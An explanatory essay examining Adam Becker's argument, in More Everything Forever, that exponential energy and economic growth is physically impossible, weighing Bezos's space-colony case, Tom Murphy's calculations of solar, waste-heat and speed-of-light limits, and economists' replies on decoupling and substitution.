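# Adam Becker's argument that endless economic and energy growth is physically impossible

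## What does Becker claim, and whom is he answering?

Humanity's energy use has grown by roughly 2 or 3 percent a year for more than a century, and some influential plans for the far future assume that energy use and the economy will grow forever. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), his book about the technology industry, the science journalist Adam Becker argues that physics rules this out, both on Earth and in space. He is mainly answering Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, who wants people to move into space so that their energy use can keep rising. The physicist Tom Murphy had published similar calculations in 2011 and extended them from energy to the whole economy.

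Becker earned a PhD in computational cosmology in 2012, as he confirms in StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*. He has since written for newspapers and science magazines, and his first book, *What Is Real?* (2018), is about quantum physics.

*More Everything Forever* covers Mars colonies, artificial intelligence and the philosophers whose work technology billionaires have funded, as well as energy. Becker thinks one outlook, which he calls the "ideology of technological salvation", connects these subjects. It combines three beliefs: that technology can solve every problem, that growth must never stop, and that people can transcend human limits, including death. In *Um, Yeah, We're Not Colonizing Mars*, Becker describes the first belief as extending even to political polarisation and strife in the Middle East. His energy argument addresses the second belief.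 He also traces the book's title to that belief in a conversation with the cosmologist Brian Keating, Into the Impossible's *Is It Possible to Live on Mars or are we INSANE?* He says there that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects AI to deliver "permanent growth of everything".

### Why a fixed percentage matters

A quantity that grows exponentially increases by a fixed percentage each year and doubles at regular intervals. At a yearly rate *r*, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*). For 2.3 percent a year, this is 0.693 / 0.0227, or about 30 years, and tenfold growth takes about a century. Small differences in the rate have large effects over long periods. Over 500 years, a quantity grows about 87,000-fold at 2.3 percent a year and about 2.6 million-fold at 3 percent.

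Raising the limit on a quantity that grows exponentially gives surprisingly little extra time. If energy use doubles every 30 years, doubling the supply delays the limit by 30 years. A thousandfold increase in supply is about ten doublings, so it delays the limit by about 300 years. Becker's reply to Bezos relies mainly on this arithmetic.

Becker also makes the general claim that exponential trends "always end — especially when you're in a closed system like the Earth", as he told a Toronto audience in MaRS's *Infinity quest*. He was discussing the number of transistors on a computer chip, a trend the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolates in predicting the Singularity, the point at which self-improving machine intelligence makes progress extremely fast. Past trends ended for many different reasons, so they only suggest that others will end too. Becker gives a stronger argument on StarTalk,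 that such trends have to end because resources like energy are limited.

Physicists call a system "closed" when energy can cross its boundary but matter can't. Earth is nearly closed, since sunlight arrives and heat leaves but very little else comes or goes. The sunlight reaching Earth doesn't run down like fuel in a tank, so the limit is on power, meaning energy per unit of time. Humanity currently uses roughly 20 terawatts (trillion watts).

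### Bezos's case for leaving Earth

Bezos accepts the arithmetic of doubling and argues from it. Quartz printed his reasoning at length, from an interview with the head of the German media company Axel Springer. He says a human body runs on about 100 watts, like a light bulb, while people in developed countries each use about 11,000 watts, counting everything their civilisation consumes. That use has compounded at a few percent a year for a century or more. If that growth continues for a few hundred more years, Bezos says, people would have to cover the entire surface of the Earth in solar cells.

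He has given different dates. At Seattle's Museum of Flight in 2016, according to Crosscut (2020), he put it less than 500 years away at 3 percent annual growth. A version of the argument in Fast Company gives only a couple of hundred years, starting from the claim that solar cells covering Nevada could power the world today. The shorter figure roughly follows from that claim. Nevada covers about 1/1,800 of the Earth's surface, so expanding from Nevada to the whole surface would take a little under eleven doublings, or about 250 years at 3 percent a year.

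Bezos thinks greater efficiency has never stopped energy use from growing and won't now. Inverse's *Blue Origin's Jeff Bezos Details His Radical Vision for Colonies in Space* reports his example that computers have become a trillion times more efficient, and people responded by using far more computing. If efficiency won't stop the growth, the remaining option on Earth is to cap energy use. Bezos calls that future "stasis". He says it would mean "population control combined with energy rationing", in a passage that Becker quotes in the book and that Making New Worlds' *Extrapolating to Infinity (and Beyond)* reproduces.

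Bezos's alternative is a fleet of giant rotating space stations based on a design by the physicist Gerard O'Neill. Bezos told the head of the publisher Axel Springer that the solar system could easily support a trillion people, including a thousand Einsteins and a thousand Mozarts, with resources and solar power "unlimited for all practical purposes".

By Bezos's own figures, a trillion people using 11,000 watts each would need 11,000 terawatts, about 550 times what humanity uses now. Growth of 3 percent a year would reach that level in a little over two centuries. The trillion people would then have only the energy standard of today's rich countries, and anyone who thought a cap on energy meant stasis would have the same reason to expand again.

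The weakest part of Bezos's case is probably his inference that a cap on energy use would lead to rationing, which isn't a question of physics. Energy use per person could level off without rationing because people have enough. Becker quotes others who share Bezos's fear, such as the technologist Ben Reinhardt, who says that "sustainability means perpetual scarcity". In his summary of the book, Becker attributes Bezos's worry about stagnation to faulty reasoning and "long-discredited ideas about sociology and history", though he doesn't say there which ideas he means.

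### What Becker concedes and what he denies

Becker agrees with Bezos about the Earth. "He's right about that", he told the reporter Rei Takver of the climate news site DeSmog, in *Tech Billionaires' AI Space Empire Fantasies* (2026): at the current growth rate, energy use would match all the sunlight the planet receives in a few hundred years. Becker adds two qualifications. He expects energy use to stop growing long before then, for many other reasons. And if it somehow didn't, the waste heat would boil the oceans. (Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which a planet can shed only by radiating it to space.)

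Becker denies that leaving Earth removes the limit. He explained this most fully to the journalist Christopher Ketcham, in CounterPunch's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* (2025). Becker says he likes how explicit Bezos is, because Bezos asks for energy use *per person* to keep growing indefinitely, a claim that can be checked. "If you go to space, you still run out", Becker answers. By his figures, energy use growing at the historical rate would take up the Sun's whole output in about a thousand years, and the output of every star in the observable universe a couple of thousand years later. Nobody could collect that much energy, since nothing travels faster than light and most of those stars are too far away.

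This objection differs from his main one in public remarks on space, that living there would be miserable and dangerous. Becker thinks Bezos's stations would be staggeringly hard to build, and he lists radiation, low gravity and toxic soil as reasons to give up on Mars. But he hedges those claims. In the version of the Ketcham interview that Truthdig ran under the same title, he says he is not claiming that people will never live on Mars, only that they might not and that nobody can do it in the foreseeable future. He doesn't hedge his claim about endless growth, which doesn't depend on the engineering. Energy use couldn't keep doubling even if the stations worked perfectly.

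### The argument in steps

Set out in order, with the assumptions that Becker leaves unspoken filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. A quantity that grows by a fixed percentage each year will eventually exceed any fixed limit.
2. The Earth can supply, and get rid of as heat, only a limited amount of power.
3. Beyond the Earth, the power that people can reach at any given time is limited too.
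4. So energy use cannot grow exponentially forever, on Earth or in space.
5. The economy cannot grow exponentially forever unless energy use does.
6. So the economy cannot grow exponentially forever.
7. Bezos, Andreessen and others whom Becker criticises base their plans on endless growth.
8. So their plans rest on a mistake.

Steps 4, 6 and 8 are separate claims, and someone could accept the first and reject both of the others.

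Step 4 is the one Becker argues for directly. Step 3 would hold even in an infinite universe, because a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would enclose a volume that grows with the cube of time, and anything that keeps doubling eventually overtakes a cube. Step 4 rules out only growth by a fixed percentage. It leaves open growth whose percentage rate falls over time, such as adding the same amount each century, for as long as the supply allows.

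Becker gives the least support for step 5, at least in his interviews. With both Takver and Ketcham he argues from energy and makes no separate case about real GDP, which is the value of the goods and services produced in a year, adjusted for inflation. He comes nearest to one in his answer to Andreessen on Into the Impossible, where he says that "entropy and cosmology force there to be limits". The universe contains a limited amount of matter and a limited amount of energy that can still do work. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy, roughly disorder, never falls in an isolated system, so the supply of usable energy shrinks. That is a good reason to expect a limit on anything physical, but GDP measures value, and the dispute is over whether value can keep rising while physical inputs stay flat.

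On StarTalk, one of the hosts raised a version of this objection, pointing out that chips keep getting more efficient, so computing might grow while its energy needs fall. Becker replied that chip companies had to invest more and more money to get each further doubling, until the size of a silicon atom limited how small transistors could get. This is a fair answer about chips, and the limit on one kind of efficiency gain is some evidence about efficiency in general, but it is far from a proof about the economy.

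Becker hardly needs step 5 against Bezos, however, because Bezos already believes that a society whose energy use stops growing is in stasis, and that efficiency can't prevent this. If Bezos is right, step 4 is enough to rule out the permanent dynamism he hopes for, in space as well as on Earth. The missing premise matters only against people who think an economy can keep growing on a steady supply of energy, as many economists do.

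Step 7 is also weaker than it sounds. Becker describes Bezos as wanting growth forever, but "unlimited for all practical purposes" may mean only that the limit is too far off to affect any decision now. Becker also acknowledges that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of his targets, understands the limits that entropy and cosmology impose.

### Tom Murphy's earlier version

Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, published *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011) on his blog, Do the Math. He started from global energy use of 12 terawatts, or about 2,000 watts per person, and projected its continued growth. For convenience, he lowered the growth rate from 2.9 percent a year to 2.3 percent, so that energy use would increase tenfold every century. He then extended the projection beyond the Earth, as Becker would later do, and found that even as he relaxed the practical constraints,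 growth still reached limits sooner than one might expect.

The two arguments are similar in form, but that alone doesn't show that Becker took his from Murphy. He doesn't mention Murphy to Takver or Ketcham. In both conversations he starts from Bezos's calculation and agrees with it for the Earth, and with Ketcham he extends it beyond where Bezos stops. The arithmetic is simple enough that several people could have arrived at it separately, and the broader worry about growth on a finite planet goes back at least to *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Becker mentions in the book.

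The most important difference between Becker and Murphy is at step 5. Murphy argues for that step outright, which is why most of the published replies from economists are to him. Those replies predate Becker's book, so they apply to Becker's argument only to the extent that he relies on the same step.

Neither man offers the curve as a forecast. Murphy wrote at the outset that his analysis rested on "deeply flawed" assumptions, and that this was the point. He argued that if continuing today's growth leads to absurd results within a familiar stretch of time, that growth will not continue. Becker similarly says of the few centuries that Bezos allows the Earth that "we're not even going to get close to that".

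## How long could energy use keep growing?

Becker's dates and Murphy's come from the same formula. If humanity now uses power *P*, faces a limit *L* and increases its use by a fraction *r* each year, it reaches the limit after *t* years:

*t* = ln(*L* / *P*) / ln(1 + *r*)

Because the formula takes the logarithm of the limit, a limit ten times larger adds only about 101 years at 2.3 percent growth and 78 years at 3 percent. The added time is the same whether the original supply is a desert full of solar panels or a galaxy.

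In *Limits to economic growth*, a comment piece in *Nature Physics*, Murphy (2022) starts from energy use of 18 terawatts (TW), growing 2.3 percent a year. The Earth intercepts about 173,000 TW of sunlight, roughly 9,600 times as much. At that growth rate, humanity would need all of that sunlight after about 403 years (ln 9,600 / ln 1.023), which Murphy rounds to just over 400. He estimates that energy use would match the Sun's whole output in about 1,300 years, and the output of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars another 1,100 years after that.

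Starting from 18 TW, the formula gives these dates:

| Limit | Power (TW) | Years at 2.3% | Years at 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sunlight striking the Earth | 173,000 | 400 | 310 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1,350 | 1,040 |
| The Milky Way (100 billion Suns) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2,460 | 1,900 |
| 100 billion such galaxies | 3.8 × 10³⁶ | 3,580 | 2,750 |

The dates depend much more on the growth rate than on the starting level of energy use. In a 2011 post on Do the Math, Murphy started from 12 TW. Starting from 18 TW instead brings every date forward by only 18 years, while halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time until each date.

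Real technology would also fall short of these ceilings. In his textbook *Energy and Human Ambitions on a Finite Planet*, Murphy (2022) calculates that covering all the world's land with solar panels of 20 percent efficiency would yield about 6,000 TW, enough for 250 years of growth. Covering the oceans too, and raising the efficiency to a physically impossible 100 percent, would add only 140 years. He also calculates that a shell built around the Sun to capture its whole output, at the Earth's distance and using all the material in the Earth, would be less than 4 millimetres thick.

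### Checking Becker's dates

Becker gave his own estimates in the Ketcham interview, which the website Kritik Bakis reposted. He assumed that energy use would keep growing at the rate of "the past couple hundred years" but didn't give a figure for that rate. His estimate that energy use would reach the Sun's output in "like a thousand years" fits 3 percent annual growth, which gives 1,040 years, better than Murphy's 2.3 percent.

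He then allowed a couple of thousand years more to reach the output of every star in the observable universe. Murphy's round numbers, 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, imply a further increase by a factor of 10^22. That would take about 1,700 years at 3 percent annual growth and 2,200 at 2.3 percent, so this estimate is also about right.

Becker's last step is that a couple of hundred years later, "you're just using all of the energy in the universe". This switches from a rate, starlight in joules per second, to a stock, the universe's total energy. To find when the stock would run out, one has to calculate when cumulative consumption would equal that total.

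On usual estimates the observable universe contains about 1.5 × 10⁵³ kilograms of ordinary matter. Converted entirely into energy by *E* = *mc*², that is about 1.3 × 10⁷⁰ joules, or roughly 110 trillion years of all that starlight. Two hundred years of growth at 3 percent multiplies energy use by only about 370, which comes nowhere near exhausting it. Under exponential growth, total past consumption equals the current year's use divided by ln(1 + *r*), or about 34 times the current year's use at 3 percent. Working backwards from there, the stock would last about 980 years beyond the starlight date at 3 percent, and about 1,260 at 2.3 percent. (Murphy's textbook has 1,400 years for this step, because he waits until a single year's use equals the whole stock.)

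Becker's offhand figure is too short by a factor of about five. Correcting it moves the end of energy growth from roughly 3,000 years away to somewhat under 4,000, but I can't find anything in his argument that depends on the difference. Both dates are a finite time away and fairly near by cosmic standards, as his argument requires.

### Waste heat

Murphy has worked out when waste heat would boil the oceans, as Becker says it would. He sets the heat the Earth takes in equal to the heat it gives off. Written with powers of ten, his equation for the average surface temperature in kelvin is:

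*T* = [(*F*(1 − *α*) + *p* × 10^((year − 2000)/100)) / 4*σ*]^(1/4) + 33

*F* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre. Clouds, ice and ground reflect a fraction *α* of it, 29.3 percent, which leaves about 961 watts per square metre to absorb. The next term is the heat people release, which Murphy multiplies by ten every century. He starts with 14 TW in 2000 and divides that by the area of the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun, which makes *p* about 0.11 watts per square metre.

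The bottom of the fraction describes the heat going out. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre of a warm body radiates *σT*⁴ watts, where *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The 4 is there because the Earth absorbs sunlight over a disc but radiates from its whole surface, which has four times the disc's area. The final 33 degrees are the warming from greenhouse gases.

| Year | Human heat (watts per square metre of disc) | Temperature |
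| --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 0.15 | 288 K (15 °C) |
| 2300 | 110 | 295 K (22 °C) |
| 2400 | 1,100 | 342 K (69 °C) |
| About 2430 | 2,070 | 373 K (100 °C) |

Almost all the warming comes in the last century or so, because until then the heat from human energy use is tiny compared with sunlight. The temperatures are equilibrium values, and the deep ocean would lag some decades behind them. But Murphy holds the greenhouse effect constant to avoid overestimating the warming, although warmer air carries more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas.

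Murphy also compares waste heat with climate change, but he averages the two over different areas. His figure of 0.1 watts per square metre is for the disc, while the roughly 1 watt per square metre by which the Earth currently absorbs more than it emits is averaged over the whole surface. Averaged the same way, waste heat today is about 0.04 watts per square metre, closer to a thirtieth of the imbalance than a tenth. His conclusion holds anyway, because at 2.3 percent growth waste heat would still rival today's imbalance next century.

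A more serious limitation is that the equation treats all the energy humans use as new heat, when captured sunlight mostly isn't. The ground under a solar panel would have turned the same sunlight into heat anyway, so a panel warms the planet only to the extent that it is darker than what it covers. Murphy acknowledges this. He assumes a source other than sunlight in his 2011 graph, and he warns against counting the Sun twice in his textbook. If the Earth absorbed all the sunlight that reached it, the equation would give a temperature of 311 K (38 °C), which would be catastrophic but wouldn't boil the oceans.

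A solar-powered civilisation on Earth would therefore run out of sunlight before its energy use could heat the planet's surface to the boiling point of water. Switching to nuclear fusion or beaming power down from orbit would remove the sunlight limit, but continued growth would bring the surface to boiling point soon afterwards. Murphy's textbook puts that 417 years away if energy use starts at 18 TW, only about 14 years after it would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth.

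Becker needs a different limit for energy use in space, because the waste heat from Bezos's space stations would not warm the Earth. The stations would still have to get rid of that heat, but this mostly requires enough surface area to radiate it. A shell around the Sun that captured its whole output would settle at about 120 °C at the Earth's distance and about 5 °C at twice that distance.

### The speed of light

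In Murphy's calculation, energy use grows from the output of one star to that of the whole galaxy in 1,100 years. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so energy use would have to stop growing at that pace long before anyone reached most of the stars.

The same limit applies to any expanding civilisation. Even if people spread out at the speed of light, faster than any spacecraft could go, the volume they could reach would grow only as the cube of time. If stars are spread roughly evenly, the available power after *t* years would grow at a yearly rate of 3/*t*: 3 percent after 100 years, 0.3 percent after 1,000 and 0.03 percent after 10,000. Each doubling would take longer than the one before. After 1,000 years the next doubling would take 260 years, and after 10,000 it would take 2,600.

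If the expansion began today, energy use growing at 3 percent a year would exceed the power of all the stars within reach after roughly 1,600 years, when the settlers would have explored only a small part of the Milky Way. This rough estimate assumes that stars are as densely packed everywhere as they are near the Sun, at three or four per thousand cubic light years, and that every star is as bright as the Sun, though most are much dimmer.

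The galaxy is a fairly thin disc, so once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars inside it grows more like the square of time than the cube. Farther out, the accelerating expansion of the universe has already put most visible galaxies beyond the reach of anything leaving now.

In *The future of growth*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding cites a similar result for computing. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that processing power can't keep doubling at its historical pace for more than 600 years, even in a civilisation that colonises space at the speed of light. Their date comes sooner than the one for energy use because processing power has doubled much faster.

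This is the strongest part of Becker's case because it doesn't depend on which energy source people use or how well they engineer it. It would fail only if there were a way around the speed of light, and Becker told Ketcham that we won't find one in physics.

### What the second law adds

*Running out of energy* (Physics Today, 2020) discusses Bezos's worry that Earth will run out of energy and points out that energy, "being conserved, doesn't run out". That suggests people could keep growing their energy use by using the same energy again and again.

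The second law of thermodynamics rules out reusing the same energy indefinitely. Using energy preserves its amount but spreads it out as heat close to the temperature of the surroundings, which can do very little work. An engine can convert at most a fraction 1 − *T*cold/*T*hot of heat into work, with both temperatures in kelvin. For heat at the temperature of the Sun's surface, with surroundings at 288 K, the limit is about 95 percent. For air five degrees warmer than its surroundings, it is under 2 percent. A civilisation therefore needs a continual supply of concentrated energy, which is why limits on power matter.

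The law doesn't stop people from getting more value out of each joule, which is the economists' main reply to Murphy. It also doesn't bring the end of exponential growth much closer, because the supply limits and the speed of light already end it within a few thousand years.

Even constant energy use can't last forever, because stars eventually exhaust their fuel and nothing restores it. So Becker is right, in his answer to Andreessen, that no growth can be permanent. But the smallest stars will burn for trillions of years, so this limit doesn't affect anyone's plans.

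### Growth has already slowed

One objection is that nobody, including Becker and Murphy, expects energy use to grow at 2 or 3 percent a year for a thousand years. Murphy's 2022 article gives reasons to expect a slowdown: population growth will probably end, the fossil fuels that made most of the past growth possible are finite, and the growth rate of energy use has been falling for about 50 years.

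The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts world energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), or about 19 TW. That was 1.7 percent more than in 2024. Over the past 75 years, energy demand rose six-fold, or about 2.4 percent a year, so Murphy's 2.3 percent growth rate is closer to the long-run average than to growth in 2025.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, found a lower figure for 2025. According to its *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, energy demand grew by 1.3 percent, or 8 exajoules, after growing by 2 percent the year before. Growth slowed partly because cooler weather reduced the use of air conditioning. In the United States, growth rose to more than 2 percent, partly because of data centres. Demand keeps rising to 2050 in both scenarios described in the overview of the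 IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025).

Slower growth would only delay the limits. If energy use grew 1.3 percent a year from 19 TW, it would match all the sunlight striking the Earth after about 700 years and the Sun's whole output after about 2,400.

Becker also uses the historical growth rate of total energy use, whereas Bezos wants use per person to keep growing. Much of the historical growth came from population, which rose from about 2.5 billion to 8.2 billion over those 75 years, while use per person grew by only about 0.8 percent a year. If population levelled off and use per person kept growing at that rate, energy use would reach the sunlight limit in about 1,100 years. It would reach the Sun's output in about 3,800 years, rather than Becker's thousand, so growth still could not continue "indefinitely" as Bezos proposes.

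The dates change far more if growth stops being exponential. If the world's annual energy use rose by 8 exajoules every year, as the IEA says it did in 2025, power use would grow by about 0.25 TW a year and take nearly 700,000 years to match the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Bezos's claim that people must leave Earth within a few centuries and Becker's reply both depend on energy use growing by a steady percentage.

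## Must the economy stop growing when energy use does?

Real GDP measures the value of what an economy produces, not the energy used to produce it. If a restaurant's cooking improves and customers pay more for it, statisticians can record the extra value as growth even though the kitchen burns no more gas. A limit on energy use therefore limits economic growth only if that growth requires more energy.

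Becker does not explicitly link the end of energy growth to the end of economic growth, but some of his readers do. The reviewer for Making New Worlds, for example, applies Becker's general point about exponential trends to GDP.

Murphy and the economists who answered him can start from the same bookkeeping. GDP equals energy use multiplied by GDP per unit of energy, so for small rates:

growth in GDP ≈ growth in energy use + yearly fall in energy intensity

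In the world data Murphy used in 2022, energy use grew by roughly 2 percent a year and energy intensity fell by about 1 percent, which gives economic growth of 3 percent. If energy use levelled off and intensity kept falling at the same pace, the economy would still grow by 1 percent a year and double every 70 years.

The dispute is over how long energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP, can keep falling. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) puts the end of economic growth within a few centuries by extrapolating the past relationship between energy and GDP. It acknowledges that this result would not hold if the whole world decoupled GDP from energy use.

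### Murphy's case

Murphy first considers how much efficiency can contribute to growth. *Can Economic Growth Last?*, a 2011 post on his blog Do the Math, estimated that overall efficiency had been improving by about 1 percent a year and that many devices had little room left to improve. Electric motors are already about 90 percent efficient, and the best LEDs are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. Heat engines, which account for about two-thirds of American energy use, are limited by the second law of thermodynamics. One running at 1,500 K could reach 80 percent efficiency at most, while power plants manage 30 to 40 percent. Murphy concluded that society might double its overall efficiency. At the current pace, that would take 70 years, and even a fourfold gain would take only 140.

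Energy intensity can also fall because people spend more of their money on things that need little energy, such as counselling or art. Murphy grants this and considers an economy where physical output has stopped growing, these other activities already make up half the total, and the total keeps growing tenfold every century. Physical goods would then shrink from 50 percent of the economy to 5 percent after one century and 0.5 percent after two.

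If the economy kept growing while energy use did not, food, energy and materials would become almost free relative to people's incomes. Murphy thinks this is ludicrous for necessities in fixed supply, since one person could afford to buy them all and then raise the price. If food fell to 1 percent of the economy, he adds, farmers could no longer afford what everyone else was enjoying. So he expects these goods' share of the economy to stop falling at some floor, and the rest of the economy to stop growing when it does. In his example the floor is 25 percent, which lets the economy double only once. He says the figure is arbitrary, because any floor would end growth.

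Farmers are the weakest of these examples. Farms already produce only about 1 percent of American GDP, but they employ a similarly small share of American workers, so individual farmers need not be poor. Murphy's worry applies only if farming can't operate with fewer workers.

Murphy made the argument famous in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012), a Do the Math post that reconstructs from memory his dinner conversation with an unnamed economics professor. The professor says that energy could become too cheap to worry about. Murphy presses him until he accepts that energy's share of GDP cannot fall below 1 percent. Murphy then argues that the other 99 percent cannot grow, because any attempt to expand it will raise energy prices in proportion, producing inflation but no real growth.

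### Noah Smith's replies

The economist Noah Smith, who trained as a physicist, wrote a scathing rebuttal and later reposted it on his blog, Noahpinion, because people were still citing the dialogue. He doubts that a real professor would have conceded so much. (Murphy says in the comments under his post that the economist later read it and commended him on the account.)

Smith agrees that exponential growth must end, but denies that economists assume otherwise. When economists model long-term growth, he says, they mean a trend lasting longer than a decade or two. His graduate teacher, Miles Kimball, labelled 100 years the "very long term" and wrote beside it "(all human problems solved)". This is a fair defence of economists, but it does not refute Murphy's conclusion. It also does not support Bezos's case for leaving Earth, which depends on growth over centuries.

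Smith next considers the professor's suggestion that people could live in virtual mansions, enjoying more each year while using little extra energy. Murphy had answered that some people would refuse. Smith points out that their refusal doesn't matter, because average output can rise even if a hundred holdouts gain nothing.

Murphy's better objection was that a virtual world might need a supercomputer for each person, and the one at his university used 5 megawatts, 50,000 times as much power as a human body. However, McKibben's *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?* reproduces an Nvidia marketing executive's claim that running certain language models became 100,000 times as efficient in a decade. The figure covers one kind of computing and comes from a company that sells the chips, so it is weak evidence about the whole economy. Still, it suggests that Murphy was too quick to treat the power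 needs of computers in 2012 as an obstacle.

Smith's best-known reply is that air is vital and finite, yet it costs nothing and nobody tries to corner the market. Murphy could answer that there is far more air than anyone wants to breathe, whereas under a cap people would be using all the available energy, so it would have a price, as land does. But Smith is right that being vital doesn't make something expensive. Its price depends on what people would pay for a little more of it. If the last few terawatts heated swimming pools, energy would sell for what pool owners would pay, even though the first few terawatts kept everyone alive.

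Finally, Smith points to the epilogue to the dialogue, where Murphy concedes that life could keep improving on steady energy use and that this would be a form of growth, though he prefers to call it "development". Smith says this concedes the whole argument, because economists count such improvements as growth. It does contradict Murphy's claim that the other 99 percent would be stuck, but Murphy doesn't concede exponential growth. He says improvement might continue for thousands of years, though he doubts it could do so at 2 percent a year.

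### Why a floor doesn't stop growth

A small example, which is neither Murphy's nor Smith's, can show a more basic problem with Murphy's argument. Suppose an economy starts out producing 100 units of physical goods and 100 units of everything else, all priced at $1. Physical output never grows, other output grows 2 percent a year, and people always spend half their money on each.

After a year there are 102 units of other goods. If they still cost $1 each, people spend $102 on them and another $102 on the 100 physical units, whose price rises to $1.02. Total spending rises 2 percent, from $200 to $204. About half of that increase is inflation, because prices rose 2 percent on half of what people buy, and the rest is real growth of about 1 percent. If this continues for a century, real GDP will be 2.7 times as large, while physical output is unchanged and still takes half of all spending.

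A floor on the physical share of the economy doesn't by itself stop growth. With the 1 percent floor from the dialogue, the economy would grow at 1.98 percent a year instead of 2. Murphy is right that scarce necessities would become more expensive compared with other things, but he treats the higher price as if it cancelled out all the extra output. His figures of 50, 5 and 0.5 percent rest on a related assumption, that a unit of physical goods always exchanges for the same amount of other goods, even as physical goods become relatively scarce.

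The example fixes the spending shares by assumption. In reality they depend on how readily people accept other goods in place of physical ones, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that when one good becomes 1 percent dearer relative to another, people buy about 2 percent less of it relative to the other. A standard formula for combining the two kinds of output is:

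*Y* = [½*P*^*ρ* + ½*S*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*P* is physical output, *S* is other output, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − *ρ*). An elasticity of exactly 1 gives the constant shares of the example. With *P* fixed and *S* growing at 2 percent a year, the results differ greatly:

| Elasticity | Real GDP after 100 years | After 200 years | Upper limit | Physical share of spending after 200 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
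| 0.5 | 1.8 times today's | 2.0 times | 2 times | 98% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 7.2 times | None | 50% |
| 2 | 3.4 times | 17 times | None | 12% |

If substitution is poor (an elasticity below 1), output has a ceiling no matter how abundant the other goods become. This supports Murphy's conclusion and fits his description of demand for critical resources as inelastic. But growth stops here because physical goods end up taking nearly all of people's spending, whereas Murphy argues that it stops because their share settles at some small level.

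### Cost disease

Economists have studied the poor-substitution case as Baumol's cost disease. In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries with fast-growing productivity tend to lose share of the economy to those with slow-growing productivity. Aghion, Jones and Jones model this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with an elasticity of substitution below 1. They call the result a "weak link" economy, because output depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. In *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti also assume an elasticity below 1 when they estimate how much automation contributed to past growth.

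In the model that Aghion and colleagues use, farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of rich economies because machines made their goods abundant and cheap, and people didn't buy enough extra to make up for the lower prices. So this decline, which optimists like to cite, doesn't necessarily show that people are moving on from physical goods. By the same logic, if physical output stopped growing while everything else grew quickly, the physical share would rise.

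Weak links don't have to end growth, though. In the model, human labour is the weak link, and the economy still grows steadily if people automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The equivalent for energy would be to keep reducing how much each essential good requires. That is harder to do forever, because many tasks would still need some energy even after they no longer needed any labour. Heating a litre of water by one degree will always take 4,184 joules, as Murphy tells the professor, though better insulation might reduce how much water people need to heat.

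The formula also assumes that people's demand for physical goods rises in proportion to their income, which is plainly false for food. If a steady supply already gives everyone as much food, warmth and travel as they want, its fixed size needn't limit the rest of the economy. Aghion and colleagues mention changes in spending as people get richer as another possible reason for farming's decline, and the more important that reason is, the weaker the decline is as evidence of poor substitution. Nobody has been able to observe the relevant elasticity of substitution either, because physical output has never stopped growing for a century while the rest of the economy kept growing.

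Even with the ceiling, living standards might still improve greatly. Coey (2025) argues in *Beware arguments from cost disease* that weak overall growth is compatible with such improvement, and in the bounded case above, people still end up with nearly twice today's output.

### The Limits to Growth and the record since

Economists had a similar dispute in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) presented computer simulations of population, food, industry, resources and pollution, most of which ended in collapse before 2100. Even doubling the resources, recycling aggressively and controlling pollution didn't prevent collapse. The simulated world avoided it only when industrial output was capped and births were held equal to deaths from 1975.

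William Nordhaus and other economists attacked the book, largely because its model gave too small a role to prices and new technology, which help people find substitutes when something becomes scarce. Other forecasts from the period also gave them reason to be suspicious. Naudé (2023), in *Melancholy Hues*, recalls Paul Ehrlich's prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and a 1960 paper in *Science* whose extrapolation had world population approaching infinity on 13 November 2026. By the 2010s, the death rate from famine had instead fallen to about a hundredth of its 1960s level.

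Murphy defends the book by saying that it explored patterns and didn't make predictions, and that events so far haven't departed much from the runs that end in collapse. The match with events is weak support, because many of those runs show growth until they collapse around the middle of this century. He also notes that the book tracked physical quantities rather than money. It implied that economic growth would end without explaining why it had to, and he meant his 2022 article to supply that explanation.

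More recent arguments are about decoupling. In some rich countries, carbon dioxide emissions have fallen in absolute terms while GDP grew. A degrowth advocate, replying on Resilience to the technology writer Andrew McAfee, accepts that this is true even after counting the emissions from making imported goods. But a country can cut emissions by replacing coal with wind and use as much energy as before, so falling emissions don't show that an economy can keep growing when its energy use doesn't.

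In Cato Unbound, the ecological economist Giorgos Kallis writes that resource use rises with GDP even in service economies such as the United States and Britain. Murphy cites a study that found much of Switzerland's apparent decoupling came from moving industry abroad. World energy use is still rising, so the global decoupling of GDP from energy use is only relative.

Parrique (2025), in *A response to Daniel Susskind*, concludes that those who defend growth bear the burden of proof. That is reasonable when deciding whether to rely on decoupling to prevent environmental damage over the next few decades. It is less persuasive on whether an economy *could* grow on capped energy, because people have had more energy to use almost every year and so have had little reason to find out how they would manage without the increase.

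Naudé isn't typical of the economists Murphy complains about either. He agrees that growth can't continue indefinitely and doubts that complete decoupling is possible, but he also thinks deliberately shrinking the economy would fail.

Murphy also warns that loans, pensions and investment all depend on growth, so the end of growth could bring down the financial system. *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (2025) reports that zero-growth scenarios are generally no less stable than growing ones, even with interest-bearing debt. The result comes from a simulated economy, but it is evidence against treating a financial collapse as inevitable.

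### Growing forever on fixed energy

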